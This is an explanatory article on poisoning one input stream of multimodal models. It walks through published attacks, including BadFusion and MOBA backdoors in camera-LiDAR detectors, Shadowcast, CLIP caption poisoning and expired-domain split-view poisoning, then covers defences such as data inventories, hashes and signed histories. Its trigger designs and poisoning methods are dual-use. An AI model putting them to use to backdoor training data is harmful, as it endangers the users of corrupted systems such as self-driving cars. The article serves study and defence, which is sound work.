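# Selective modality poisoning: corrupting one sensor or data stream of a multimodal model

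## What it means to poison one modality

A multimodal machine-learning model takes in more than one kind of input, such as photographs with captions, video with sound, or camera images with distance measurements from LiDAR, the laser scanner found on many self-driving cars. Each kind of input is called a modality, or stream. Data poisoning means altering a model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. In selective, or single-modality, poisoning, the attacker alters one input stream of a training sample and leaves the others unchanged.

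Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) has no separate class for poisoning one modality. It sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, regardless of the kind of data. It lists the resilience of multimodal models to poisoning as an open challenge.

A training record in a driving dataset might consist of a camera frame of a street, the LiDAR sweep from the same moment (a cloud of points, each with a position in space) and a label, here a set of three-dimensional boxes around the cars. An attacker could add a small pattern to the frame and leave the sweep unchanged. If the label is also unchanged, the record does little harm, because the frame, sweep and boxes all still indicate a car. At worst, the model learns a weak link between the pattern and cars. The record becomes dangerous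 if the attacker also replaces the label with a false one. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of attack on camera-LiDAR detectors, which aims to make the detector shrink the boxes around vehicles or miss the vehicles altogether.

Training treats such a record like any other. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the gap, or loss, between the model's output and the label it has been given. For the mixed dataset the total loss has two parts:

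loss on poisoned records (authentic sweep, altered frame, false label) + loss on clean records (authentic sweep, authentic frame, true label)

Almost everything in a poisoned record points to a car of normal size, and thousands of clean records with similar sweeps and frames are labelled with a normal box. Only the pattern distinguishes the poisoned records, so the easiest way to make both parts of the loss small is to keep the ordinary behaviour and let the pattern override it. The authentic sweep doesn't protect the model by itself, because training on these records pushes the model to disregard the sweep whenever the pattern appears.

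### How several streams become one output

How easily a pattern in one stream can control the output depends on where the model combines the streams. Most multimodal models begin with encoders, networks that turn each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs get embeddings that are close together.

Early fusion joins the streams' features before the model makes any decision. The simplest version concatenates an image embedding z1 and a text embedding z2 into [z1; z2] and passes the result to one classifier, as in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026). The camera-LiDAR detectors that Chaturvedi and colleagues attack join features point by point. They project each LiDAR point onto the image and attach the camera features at that spot to the point. Parts of the image where no LiDAR point lands contribute little or nothing.

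A late-fusion model makes a separate prediction from each stream and then combines the predictions. If the LiDAR branch gives "car" a probability of 0.9 and a corrupted camera branch gives it 0.1, a plain average is 0.5. The camera branch lowers the result but cannot cancel the LiDAR branch's contribution. Many systems replace the average with a small classifier trained on the branches' probabilities. This changes the security problem because the classifier learns how much to rely on each branch, and it learns this from the same poisoned data.

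Contrastive image-text training, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP, needs no class labels. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pairs of pictures and captions. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) explains that a batch of N pairs contains N true matches and N² − N mismatches. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two embeddings point the same way) of the matches and lowers that of the mismatches. The paper's batch size of 128 gives 128 matches and 16,256 mismatches. The caption serves as the label, because training moves a photo's embedding towards that of whatever text is paired with it. After training, the same comparison gives a similarity score for any image and text. The usual score is CLIPScore, which dataset builders use to remove badly matched pairs.

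Most models that chat about pictures use another design. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) explain in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* that builders traditionally take a pretrained language model, add a pretrained image encoder and continue training on image-text data. A projection layer converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same length as those that represent words, and these go into the language model's input alongside the text. Some newer models have no image encoder. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) cut a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and project each patch directly. In both designs the language model processes the picture and words together, and no stage produces an answer from the picture alone that an auditor could compare with an answer from the text.

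Authors use "early" and "late" to mean quite different things. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of models for cancer data, uses them in yet another way.

| Work | "Early" fusion | "Late" fusion |
|---|---|---|
| *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* | Join the embeddings | Train a classifier on each stream's probabilities |
| *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* | Merge raw or barely processed inputs (joining embeddings is "intermediate") | Combine each stream's predictions |
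| Shukor and colleagues | One network takes text and image patches, with no image encoder | A separate encoder processes the image first |
| Liew and colleagues | Image-text data from the first step of training | Image-text data only after text-only training |

Shukor and colleagues call a chat model with an image encoder in front "late". Liew and colleagues would call the same design "early" if its training had included images from the start. It is also early by the older criterion, which is whether the streams meet before or after a decision, because no decision is made until the language model has processed both. From here on, "early" and "late" follow the older criterion, because it is the useful one for tracing a poisoned stream.

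### Four cases under one name

*Backdooring Multimodal Learning* (Han, Wu and colleagues) gives a notation that covers all these models. A training sample with K streams is (x1, ..., xK, y), where y is the label. The attacker picks a set S of one or more streams. The model then trains on an altered version, xi', of each stream in S, the original version of the others, and the label y'. In the paper, y' is always the attacker's target, but it helps to allow y' = y too. Poisoning is single-modality when S has one member and whole-sample when it has all K. There are 2^K − 1 possible choices of S, which means three for an image with a question and seven for camera, LiDAR and radar. With three or more streams, S can also contain several streams but not all of them, and the literature has no settled name for those cases.

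S denotes what the attacker altered, but the damage may appear in a different modality. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) tabulates attacks by both the modality altered and the modality affected, since an altered sound track can, for instance, corrupt a model's text output.

Researchers use the single term "multimodal poisoning" for four situations that differ in what they require of the attacker and what evidence they leave.

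In supervised learning, the attacker often alters both one stream and the label, producing (x1', x2, y'). Many attacks presented as "single-modality" are of this kind. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe their attacker as compromising only the camera inputs, which is accurate for the inputs, but their procedure also replaces the label. Han and colleagues do the same with visual question answering, where a model receives a photo and a question about it. In one of their examples, they alter only the question, and the model's answer changes from "woman" to "wallet"; the poisoned training samples had "wallet" as the correct answer. Someone who can add files to an image archive but cannot influence the annotations cannot mount either attack as published. For anyone assessing a real data pipeline, whether an attacker can change the labels matters at least as much as which sensor is exposed.

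Clean-label poisoning also alters one stream, but the label or caption still looks correct to a person. The best-known image-text example is *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It starts with a picture of one concept, such as Joe Biden, and changes it so slightly that people see no difference, but its embedding moves close to that of a picture of Donald Trump. The accompanying text describes Biden. Training links this text to the Trump-like embedding, and the model later describes real photos of Trump as Biden.

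Whether Shadowcast is a clean-label attack depends on the definition. Xu and colleagues call an attack clean-label when the image and text of each poisoned sample agree. NIST uses the term when the attacker has no control over the labels of the poisoned samples. The Shadowcast attacker writes the texts, with the help of a language model, to bring out the intended concept, so the attack meets the first definition but not NIST's. The first definition is the one that matters to a reviewer looking through samples, while NIST's matters more to someone working out who could have carried out the attack. NIST adds that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than attacks that change the label, but assume a more realistic attacker. From here on, "clean-label" means that image and text agree.

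In re-pairing, the attacker combines parts of two authentic samples, (x1, x2) and (v1, v2), into a false pair (x1, v2) without changing any content. Yang and colleagues put captions about sheep next to photographs of aeroplanes, so that a search for sheep would bring up aircraft. An integrity check on the individual files would find nothing wrong, because each photo and caption is real and only the match is false. It seems better to treat re-pairing as its own category, though it could also be classed as single-modality poisoning, since the attacker has swapped the image beside a given caption, or as relabelling, since the caption is the label in contrastive training. Xu and colleagues class mismatched pairs as "dirty-label" because a person who looks at the picture and text together can see the problem, which distinguishes these pairs from Shadowcast samples. An attacker could conceivably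 re-pair sensor data too, for example by joining a camera frame to a LiDAR sweep from a different moment, and a person would have a much harder time noticing that mismatch.

Whole-sample poisoning alters or fabricates every stream, giving (x1', ..., xK', y'). The dual-key backdoor, which Han and colleagues use for comparison, plants one pattern in the image and another in the question, and activates only when both are present. Altering more streams does not always make an attack stronger. When Han and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the samples for a model that recognises speech from sound and lip movements, altering both streams worked less well than altering either alone. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) reports that adding image poisoning to text poisoning in an image generator made almost no visible difference.

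### Training time and use time

All four cases happen before or during training. A lot of research on "attacks on one sensor" instead covers false inputs to a trained model. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a trained model err. Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal, such as laser pulses that make a LiDAR register objects that are not there. NIST calls changes to a deployed model's inputs "evasion" and reserves "poisoning" for the training stage.

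Poisoning one modality can closely resemble attacking one modality at use time. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) perturbs one of a model's k input streams and leaves the other k − 1 clean. It found that standard fusion models were vulnerable even when most streams were clean, although a model with redundant inputs should ideally fall back on the clean ones. The model's parameters are sound in that setting, so the attacker has to find a weakness that ordinary training happened to leave, while a poisoner creates one. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that poisoned behaviour also stays in the model long after deployment, whereas an attack at use time depends on inputs that the attacker has to craft.

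A false sensor reading that fools a deployed model is evasion, but it becomes poisoning if someone later trains a model on it. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their intrusion detectors on data collected during operation, because the plant's normal signals drift. NIST cites work in which an attacker exploits this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period, so that the detector later misses the real attack.

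A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. It requires access at both training and deployment, because the attacker puts the trigger into training samples and somebody later has to present it to the deployed model. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Targeted poisoning uses no trigger. It changes the model's response to particular unmodified inputs, as with the Shadowcast model and ordinary photos of Trump. A buyer who knew which subject to test could in principle find the poison. Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall. Kapoor and colleagues mention WaveFuzz, an audio attack that does this with imperceptible noise and unchanged labels.

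The distinction between backdoors and targeted poisoning is not always clear. The survey describes "shadow-activated" backdoors, which are triggered when a conversation turns to a certain object, without any inserted pattern. These are hard to distinguish from targeted poisoning except by name.

The poisoned stream also need not be the one the attacker later uses to activate the backdoor. *Under the Skin* (2026) uses separate notation for the two. Its attacker has a model with a backdoor planted in one modality, such as text, and searches for a change to another, such as the image, that produces the backdoor's output. "A text backdoor" can therefore mean that somebody poisoned the text in training or that text triggers the behaviour, so it is worth checking which one an author means.

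### The measures, with one worked example

Five numbers recur throughout the research. Suppose a company has 100,000 driving records, and an attacker has altered the camera frame and the label in 200 of them so that the model overlooks cars that carry a trigger. The company trains one model on the full set, then runs a filter over the data so it can train again.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
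|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | Share of training samples that the attacker altered | 200 of 100,000 = 0.2% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted | Misses the car in 450 of 500 scenes with the trigger = 90% |
| Clean performance | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Correct on 1,840 of 2,000 ordinary scenes = 92% |
| Recall | Share of poisoned samples that the filter removes | 196 of 200 = 98% |
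| False positive rate | Share of clean samples that the filter removes by mistake | 4,990 of 99,800 = 5% |

The poison rate counts samples, not files. Under Han and colleagues' definition, a record with an altered frame and an altered sweep counts once, so a single-modality attack and a whole-sample attack at the same rate can involve very different amounts of tampering. Rates in this field are often tiny. Yang and colleagues attacked one of their datasets with 125 image-text pairs, or 0.08%.

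Attack success and clean performance both need to be measured against a model trained on clean data. If that model also overlooks 10 of the 500 cars, 2 percentage points of the attack success rate are not caused by the attack. If it scores 92.2% on ordinary scenes, the poisoned model's 92% will not raise suspicion.

The filter's figures in the table are close to real ones. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, report an average recall of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4% for their image-text filter over 19 attack set-ups. Because poison is so rare, such rates mean that the filter removes about 25 clean records with every poisoned one. The 4 poisoned records left in the example, about 0.004% of what remains, may or may not be enough for the attack to work. Han and colleagues got success rates above 96% on question answering with 0.005%, though that was 22 samples, which they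 had selected for their influence on training. High recall therefore doesn't establish that the attack has failed, and the only way to find out is to retrain the model and measure the attack's success rate.

Attack success rate is also the least standardised of the five. Han and colleagues use two criteria in one paper. For speech recognition, the target word must appear in the transcript, while for question answering, the output must match none of the human annotators' answers. Yang and colleagues measure how often the attacker's image appears in the first 1, 5 or 10 search results. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a review of 16 papers on multimodal backdoors, found that definitions of the rate vary between studies and that 14 of the 16 used custom or privately built datasets. A 95% rate in one paper and an 80% rate in another may not measure the same thing, so ranking attacks or defences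 by these figures is safe only where one team has run them all under the same conditions.

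## Finding out who can alter each stream

A defence against single-modality poisoning begins with an inventory of the training data. For each stream, the defender writes down:

1. where the data come from
2. everyone who can write to the stream between its recording and the start of training
3. what those people cannot change
4. which independent record could expose a change

Labels and captions need their own entries, and so does whatever joins the streams into records, such as a list of links or the timestamps that match camera frames to LiDAR sweeps. Anyone who can edit those links or timestamps can change how authentic data is paired without altering the data itself.

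The third item matters because the defender can compare an altered stream with one the attacker cannot reach. The fourth often depends on a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The hash has to be stored somewhere the attacker cannot write. If it is on the same server as the image, whoever replaces the image can replace the hash too.

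The table covers three typical systems. The last uses federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without showing each other their data.

| System and stream | Source | Who can write to it | What they cannot change | Record that could expose a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web corpus: images | Websites, through stored links | Site owners, hosting firms, buyers of expired domains | Captions and the list of links | Hash of the original image; an older download |
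| Web corpus: captions | Text on the crawled pages | Page authors before the crawl, the dataset's maintainer after it | Images on other people's sites | Archived crawl; signed copy of the list |
| Driving data: camera | Cameras on the vehicles | Staff with access to vehicles or storage; anyone who puts an object in view | LiDAR sweeps in separate storage | Hash made in the vehicle; the LiDAR sweep |
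| Driving data: LiDAR | Laser scanners on the vehicles | The same groups, and anyone who can spoof the scanner | Camera frames in separate storage | Hash made in the vehicle; the camera frame |
| Driving data: labels | Annotation contractor | The contractor's staff | Raw recordings that the company has kept | Second annotation of a sample |
| Federated model: images and text | Each participant's private files | That participant | Other participants' files | None that the server can see |
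| Federated model: updates | Each participant's local training | That participant | Other participants' updates | Server's log of who sent what |

### Replacing images through expired domains

The web images in the first row are the best-studied case. LAION-5B, a widely used collection of more than five billion image-text pairs, stores each pair as a caption and a link to the image, so anyone training on it has to download the pictures from the original websites. The captions are fixed, but whoever owns a website can change the pictures it hosts. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, explain that maintainers publish datasets this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

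When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and decide what every link to it returns. People who download the dataset later get the buyer's image with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. The attacker needs no inside knowledge, since the list of links is public, and doesn't have to guess when anyone will download the dataset.

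A lookup of every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 showed that the share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in the English part of LAION-5B to 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. The share was generally higher in older datasets, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

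At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought at least 0.01% (about 40,000 images) of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset. For $1,000, the paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% of each dataset, but its results table gives 0.01% to 0.61%.

Buying expired domains only matters to an attacker if people still download the datasets that link to them. To check this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They used strict criteria to exclude ordinary web crawlers and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

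They then tested whether controlling the images alone is enough, using a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose images were on purchasable domains. They replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture. A CLIP model trained on the altered dataset gave the picture the false label for 60% of the targets. A second version used captions of entries that the dataset marks as unsafe, to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject harmless pictures. It worked for 90% of them. Each target required altering 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each version would have cost no more than $1,000 in total. The success rates are rough because each version had only ten targets and they trained only one model.

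In this attack, someone who cannot edit captions re-pairs them with a different image. Earlier work on poisoning image-text models had assumed that the attacker supplies both the image and the caption. Here the attacker reads the public captions and picks those that already contain the right word, so fixed captions give less protection than one might expect from an inventory. The attack even meets NIST's definition of clean-label poisoning, although anyone who looked at the pairs would see that they don't match. A routine search for duplicate images would probably also find it, because one picture appears under 1,000 captions.

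Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done this in practice. They searched for domains where both the images and the owner had changed since the dataset's release. They had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), and found one such domain by comparing how the images looked. It belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement to every request. They found none in LAION-400M, but about 183 million of its images had changed by August 2022, and they could check only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved.

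This research found no real-world case of single-stream poisoning, through expired domains or any other route. The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued with other US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies. Its warning about expired domains relies on the same 2023 study and names no incident. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because the one systematic search covered two datasets and is four years old.

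### Integrity hashes and their limits

As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a hash of every image. The maintainer computes H(x) from the original image x and stores it beside the link and caption. The downloader computes H(x') from the file it receives and discards the file if the two values differ. With a strong hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a different image that passes.

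Websites resize, crop and re-encode their images for harmless reasons, and each change alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the CC3M images downloaded in 2018 with those at the same links in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. Rejecting every image whose hash had changed would have discarded 62% of those still available. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the expected perceptual hash.

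A matching hash also proves only that the image is the one the maintainer hashed. An image poisoned before then passes every later check. The crawl and the hashing can be months apart. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the LAION datasets, reports that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023, in response to the work by Carlini and colleagues, while the underlying web crawl ended in September 2022. Any hash made from a fresh download would have matched the image as downloaded, including any changes made since the crawl.

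LAION describes these as MD5 hashes, although Carlini and colleagues mention SHA-256. MD5 is the weaker of the two. It is still impractical to create a file that matches the MD5 hash of someone else's existing image, but a person who supplied the original image could have prepared two different files with the same hash.

An image hash also doesn't protect the caption. The hashes in an earlier LAION-5B release covered the text of the link and caption but not the image. To detect whether an image has been paired with a different caption, the maintainer has to sign the link, caption and image hash as one record.

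Many large datasets now come with hashes. Carlini and colleagues list six that added them after their warning, including CC3M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released a SHA-256 hash for each image in *DataComp*'s CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs. LAION's 2024 revision, Re-LAION-5B, relies on the 2023 hashes. COYO-700M has only perceptual hashes. When Carlini and colleagues checked three datasets that appeared after the first version of their 2023 study, they found no hashes.

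A dataset may come with hashes that downloaders don't check. About three-quarters of the requests to the domains that Carlini and colleagues bought came from one downloader, img2dataset. According to its manual on PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the program computes a SHA-256 hash of each file by default but compares it with the published one only if the user turns that option on. A default download therefore records hashes of whatever the websites returned, poisoned or not. An auditor should ask for the downloader's settings and the number of files it rejected, which are much more informative than whether the dataset comes with hashes.

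### Who writes the text

Captions in a web corpus usually come from alt-text, the description that a page's author attaches to a picture. The picture may be hosted on someone else's site, so the author can choose the words without controlling the image. The author has to do this before the crawl, so hashes made afterwards won't detect it.

Sites that anyone can edit present a similar problem. Wikipedia's volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but model builders train on periodic copies of the site, and an edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. The copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time edits to be included. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, with estimates for other languages ranging from 0.95% to 25.3%. Limits on editing and bans would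 reduce these figures. The study concerns text in general, but a builder who takes descriptions for a multimodal dataset from Wikipedia faces the same risk.

The remedy is to hold each copy for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute window.

Open web crawls have no trusted original to hash and no moderator. The NSA suggests accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, and advises organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data not to use it. The first suggestion would exclude many authentic pairs, since most photographs have probably never appeared with the same caption on several sites.

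### Data vendors and downloaded encoders

Buying data replaces thousands of unknown contributors with one supplier, who may be able to alter every stream. A buyer can limit that access by splitting the work. If a driving company hashes its recordings before sending them to an annotation contractor, it can check that they come back unchanged. The contractor then controls only the labels, which the company can check by having a second contractor relabel a random sample.

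The required sample size depends on the poison rate. If 0.2% of the labels are false, about 1,500 random records give a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.998^1500 ≈ 0.95). At the LAION-400M experiment's rate of 0.00025%, the same chance requires about 1.2 million records. Spot checks are therefore reasonable for purchased sensor data but nearly useless for web corpora. The alternatives for web corpora are hashes or filters that need no provenance, such as the one Li and colleagues built.

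Public sensor datasets are easier to check than web corpora if the publisher distributes the recordings themselves, because every user should have the same files. Users can detect a tampered copy on a mirror by comparing it with a hash from the publisher's own site, but this won't reveal a change that the publisher made or missed.

NSA recommends keeping a signed history of purchased and collected data. The owner signs the dataset on arrival and stores it in a database that allows additions but no silent edits. Anyone who changes an item signs the change, and a resized or cropped image becomes a new entry. Before every training run, the system verifies the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails. The guidance covers datasets in general and includes no recommendation for a separate history of each stream. Owners of multimodal data should add one. Otherwise, a valid signature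 on a record may show who last handled it but not whether they changed the frame, the sweep or the label.

The agencies also advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that data and models are free of known compromised data. This is a weak promise because it covers only known problems, so a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can sign it honestly. Where possible, the agencies also ask for evidence of how the supplier filtered the data, including test results, which is more useful than the certificate.

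Downloaded encoders belong in the inventory for the same reason as data. If a pretrained image encoder has a backdoor, it can corrupt the image stream of every model built on it, even when all of the buyer's images, captions and labels are authentic. Checking the downloaded file's hash can confirm that it is the file the provider published, but doesn't verify the data used to train the encoder. The buyer also needs to know who could alter that data.

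### Participants in federated training

Federated learning has the provenance problem by design, because its purpose is to keep each participant's data private. *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacks a system in which organisations jointly adapt CLIP to a new task. They leave its encoders unchanged and train only a "prompt", a short series of vectors fed into the text encoder ahead of each class name. In every round, each participant trains the prompt on its own image-text pairs and uploads it. The server averages the uploads and sends back the result.

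A malicious participant trains its prompt to minimise

ordinary CLIP loss + λ × backdoor loss

where the backdoor loss falls as images with the trigger move closer to a text of the attacker's choice, and λ sets how much weight that goal gets. The first term keeps the prompt useful, and averaging then passes the planted behaviour on to everyone. Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% with only a small share of malicious participants. This is not purely single-modality poisoning even when the trigger is only in the images, because the attacker also controls the local text and the uploaded prompt.

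The server in this scenario has no access to the participants' data, training logs or gradients, and Zhang and colleagues assume that it doesn't inspect individual prompts either. An operator can change that last condition by logging every upload with the sender's identity, then recomputing the average without a suspected participant to see whether the behaviour disappears.

Privacy measures can make a poisoner harder to identify. NSA recommends secure multi-party computation for federated training, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result from private inputs. When participants use it to average their updates, the server typically sees only the total, so the operator loses the individual updates, the only record that could identify a poisoner. An organisation joining such a project should find out whether the project keeps each participant's updates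 private or lets the operator trace them.

### Objects that one sensor registers more strongly

An attacker can also change a stream without access to any file, by putting an object where a data-collection vehicle will pass. A flat printed picture changes the camera frame substantially but barely affects the LiDAR's distance measurements, while an object with an unusual shape and ordinary colours can affect mainly the LiDAR. Both sensors record the scene faithfully, so every hash and signature is valid. Evidence of the attack has to come from comparing the sensors' data or from another recording of the same place.

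Poisoning training data this way is difficult. The object has to appear in enough recordings, and the annotators still label what they see, so the attacker lacks the false label that many backdoors depend on. LiDAR may be an exception, because annotators often draw three-dimensional boxes directly on the point cloud. If something has distorted the cloud before they start, they may draw the wrong box or none. An inventory should therefore record which stream the annotators work from, because anyone who can alter that stream also has some influence over the labels.

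## How one corrupted sensor gets through fusion

Builders of self-driving cars often count a second sensor as a safety measure, and it is one when each sensor detects objects separately and the results are combined with fixed weights. If someone tampers with the camera images, the LiDAR still registers a car-sized object ahead, so the detector should still find the car. Most recent detectors instead combine features from both sensors and learn from training data how much each feature should count. An attacker who poisons the data can therefore influence the weights as well as the input, and how much the uncorrupted sensor helps depends on how the detector combines the features.

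### A trigger in the camera frames

The most direct test is BadFusion, which alters camera frames and labels but leaves the LiDAR sweeps unchanged. Chaturvedi and colleagues tried it on three camera-LiDAR detectors. They shrank the labeled boxes around cars by 75% to teach the detectors to report a much smaller vehicle whenever the trigger appeared. For comparison, they ran three older attacks designed for image-only models.

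The older attacks often failed because these detectors use the image mainly where LiDAR points land. The points are sparse, so most of a trigger's pixels never reach the detector. The points also land in different places in each frame, so the pixels that reach it change too.

The triggers measured 15 × 15 pixels, or 225 in total. Suppose LiDAR points land on 9 of them at random in each frame. Two frames then share an average of 9 × 9 / 225 = 0.36 trigger pixels, and about 69% of pairs share none. If the trigger is a detailed pattern, the detector gets a different part of it each time and has little to associate with the false label. With 30 pixels per frame, the average overlap rises to 30 × 30 / 225 = 4. These estimates are rough, and actual overlaps will differ because real scans follow regular lines. But 30 pixels is realistic for BadFusion, since 25 to 35 of its trigger's pixels usually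 got through on the detector MVX-Net.

BadFusion's trigger is "fusion-aware". More of it survives the projection, and the surviving part looks much the same from frame to frame.

The experiment used KITTI, a public dataset of European street scenes, with 3,712 frames for training and 3,769 for validation. The poison rate was 15%. "Precision" in the table is mean average precision, a standard score for detectors that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections.

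| Detector | Clean precision, no poisoning | Older attacks: success | Older attacks: clean precision | BadFusion: success | BadFusion: clean precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 93.75% | 39%, 47%, 49% | 19–65% | 95.3% | 88.65% |
| Focals Conv-F | 94.8% | 5%, 7%, 8% | 94–96% | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| EPNet | 94.4% | 6%, 92%, 95% | 95% | 92.4% | 95.7% |

Fusion protected the Focals Conv-F detector against ordinary triggers. The detector behaved almost exactly like a clean one, even though 15% of its training data had false labels. The protection disappeared once the attacker accounted for the fusion step.

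The older attacks' 39 to 49% on MVX-Net is misleading because those detectors had learned to predict small boxes whether or not the trigger was there. This made their precision on ordinary scenes collapse. Nobody would deploy them, so the attacks failed as backdoors, although they still ruined the model. BadFusion reduced MVX-Net's clean precision from 93.75% to 88.65%. A buyer with a clean model for comparison would notice the drop, but one with only the poisoned model might take 88.65% for its normal performance.

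EPNet was open to two of the three older attacks, and one of them did slightly better than BadFusion. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute this to the way EPNet samples the image. For each LiDAR point it interpolates between neighbouring image features, so parts of a trigger that no point hits can still have an effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because the third attack succeeded only 6% of the time. Still, it suggests that the protection on Focals Conv-F was a side effect of ignoring most of the image, and that a detector designed to make fuller use of its camera may lose it. (The paper's text gives BadFusion 94.3% on EPNet, but in the results table that figure belongs to a version whose attacker also has the LiDAR data at deployment.)

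The attack can succeed without that data. Estimating it from the camera image reduced the attack's effectiveness by less than two percentage points on each detector. To prepare the poisoned training records, however, the attacker has to read the matching LiDAR sweeps. An inventory of who can write to each stream would miss this requirement, so it is worth recording who can read each stream too.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also trained MVX-Net to miss cars altogether, which worked 90% or 95% of the time, depending on how they falsified the labels. The shrinking attack still succeeded at least 93% of the time when they added noise to the images, compressed them or regularised the model more strongly. Its success rate fell to 79.5% when the trigger looked more like an ordinary sticker. All of these tests used edited images, so they don't show how well the attack would work with a real object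 in changing light.

### A trigger in the LiDAR sweeps

Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse attack in *MOBA*. They added a simulated trigger to KITTI's LiDAR sweeps and changed the labels, but left the training images unchanged. To test the trained detectors outside the dataset, they fixed a real object to a car and recorded about 500 matched camera and LiDAR samples at various distances and angles.

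MVX-Net, which had authentic camera images throughout training, shrank the box 95.9% of the time. Three detectors that use only LiDAR did so 90% to 94% of the time. At this poison rate, again 15%, the camera gave no visible protection at all. The results at lower rates are less clear:

| Poison rate | VoxelNet (LiDAR only) | MVX-Net (camera and LiDAR) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 69% |
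| 15% | 93.9% | 95.9% |

The gap at 10% could mean that clean images raise the amount of poison an attacker needs, but with only one figure per rate, it could also be chance. The camera may have helped the model resist attacks meant to make the car disappear, which succeeded 95.3% of the time on VoxelNet but 58.3% on MVX-Net. Even then, MVX-Net's precision on the attacked samples fell by 99.8%, so the remaining boxes were presumably of little use.

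The physical test makes MOBA stronger evidence than BadFusion in one respect, but the camera could also see the object on the car, which complicates the claim that the camera was untouched. No training image contained the object, so the detector could not have learned to react to its appearance, but an unfamiliar object might still disturb the camera features a little. Chaturvedi and colleagues also tried look-alikes that registered differently on the scanner, and some still succeeded 46% to 51% of the time. Part of the measured success may therefore have causes other than the planted pattern. The full attack succeeded 80% of the time at medium range and 100% at close and long range, which suggests that the groups of recordings were small.

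### Attacks through the less important sensor

A corrupted sensor can do significant harm even if it normally contributes little to the result. In 3D object detection, the camera is such a sensor. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) lists results for five detectors trained with different inputs. With LiDAR alone, they scored between 0.58 and 0.69 in mean average precision, and adding the camera raised the scores by only 0.01 to 0.09. The three detectors that also had a camera-only version scored between 0.23 and 0.36 with the camera alone.

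Cheng and colleagues also attacked six trained camera-LiDAR detectors without poisoning them, by putting an optimised patch on an object in the camera images and leaving the LiDAR data clean. The detectors' average confidence in the object fell from 0.73 to 0.16, well below the experiment's 0.3 threshold for a valid detection. A camera-only detector's confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.10, so the LiDAR data weakened the attack only a little.

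They explain this with a simplified network, in which each fused feature c is a weighted sum of two camera features and three LiDAR features:

c = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + w3·b1 + w4·b2 + w5·b3

If the patch changes a1 by Δ, the sum c changes by w1·Δ. The LiDAR terms stay the same, so they don't cancel the change, and the error passes into the later layers. The damage depends on the weight w1, which an attacker can increase by poisoning the training records but not by acting only at use time. So when an attacker can reach the training data, a sensor's small contribution to ordinary accuracy is even weaker evidence that corrupting it would do little harm.

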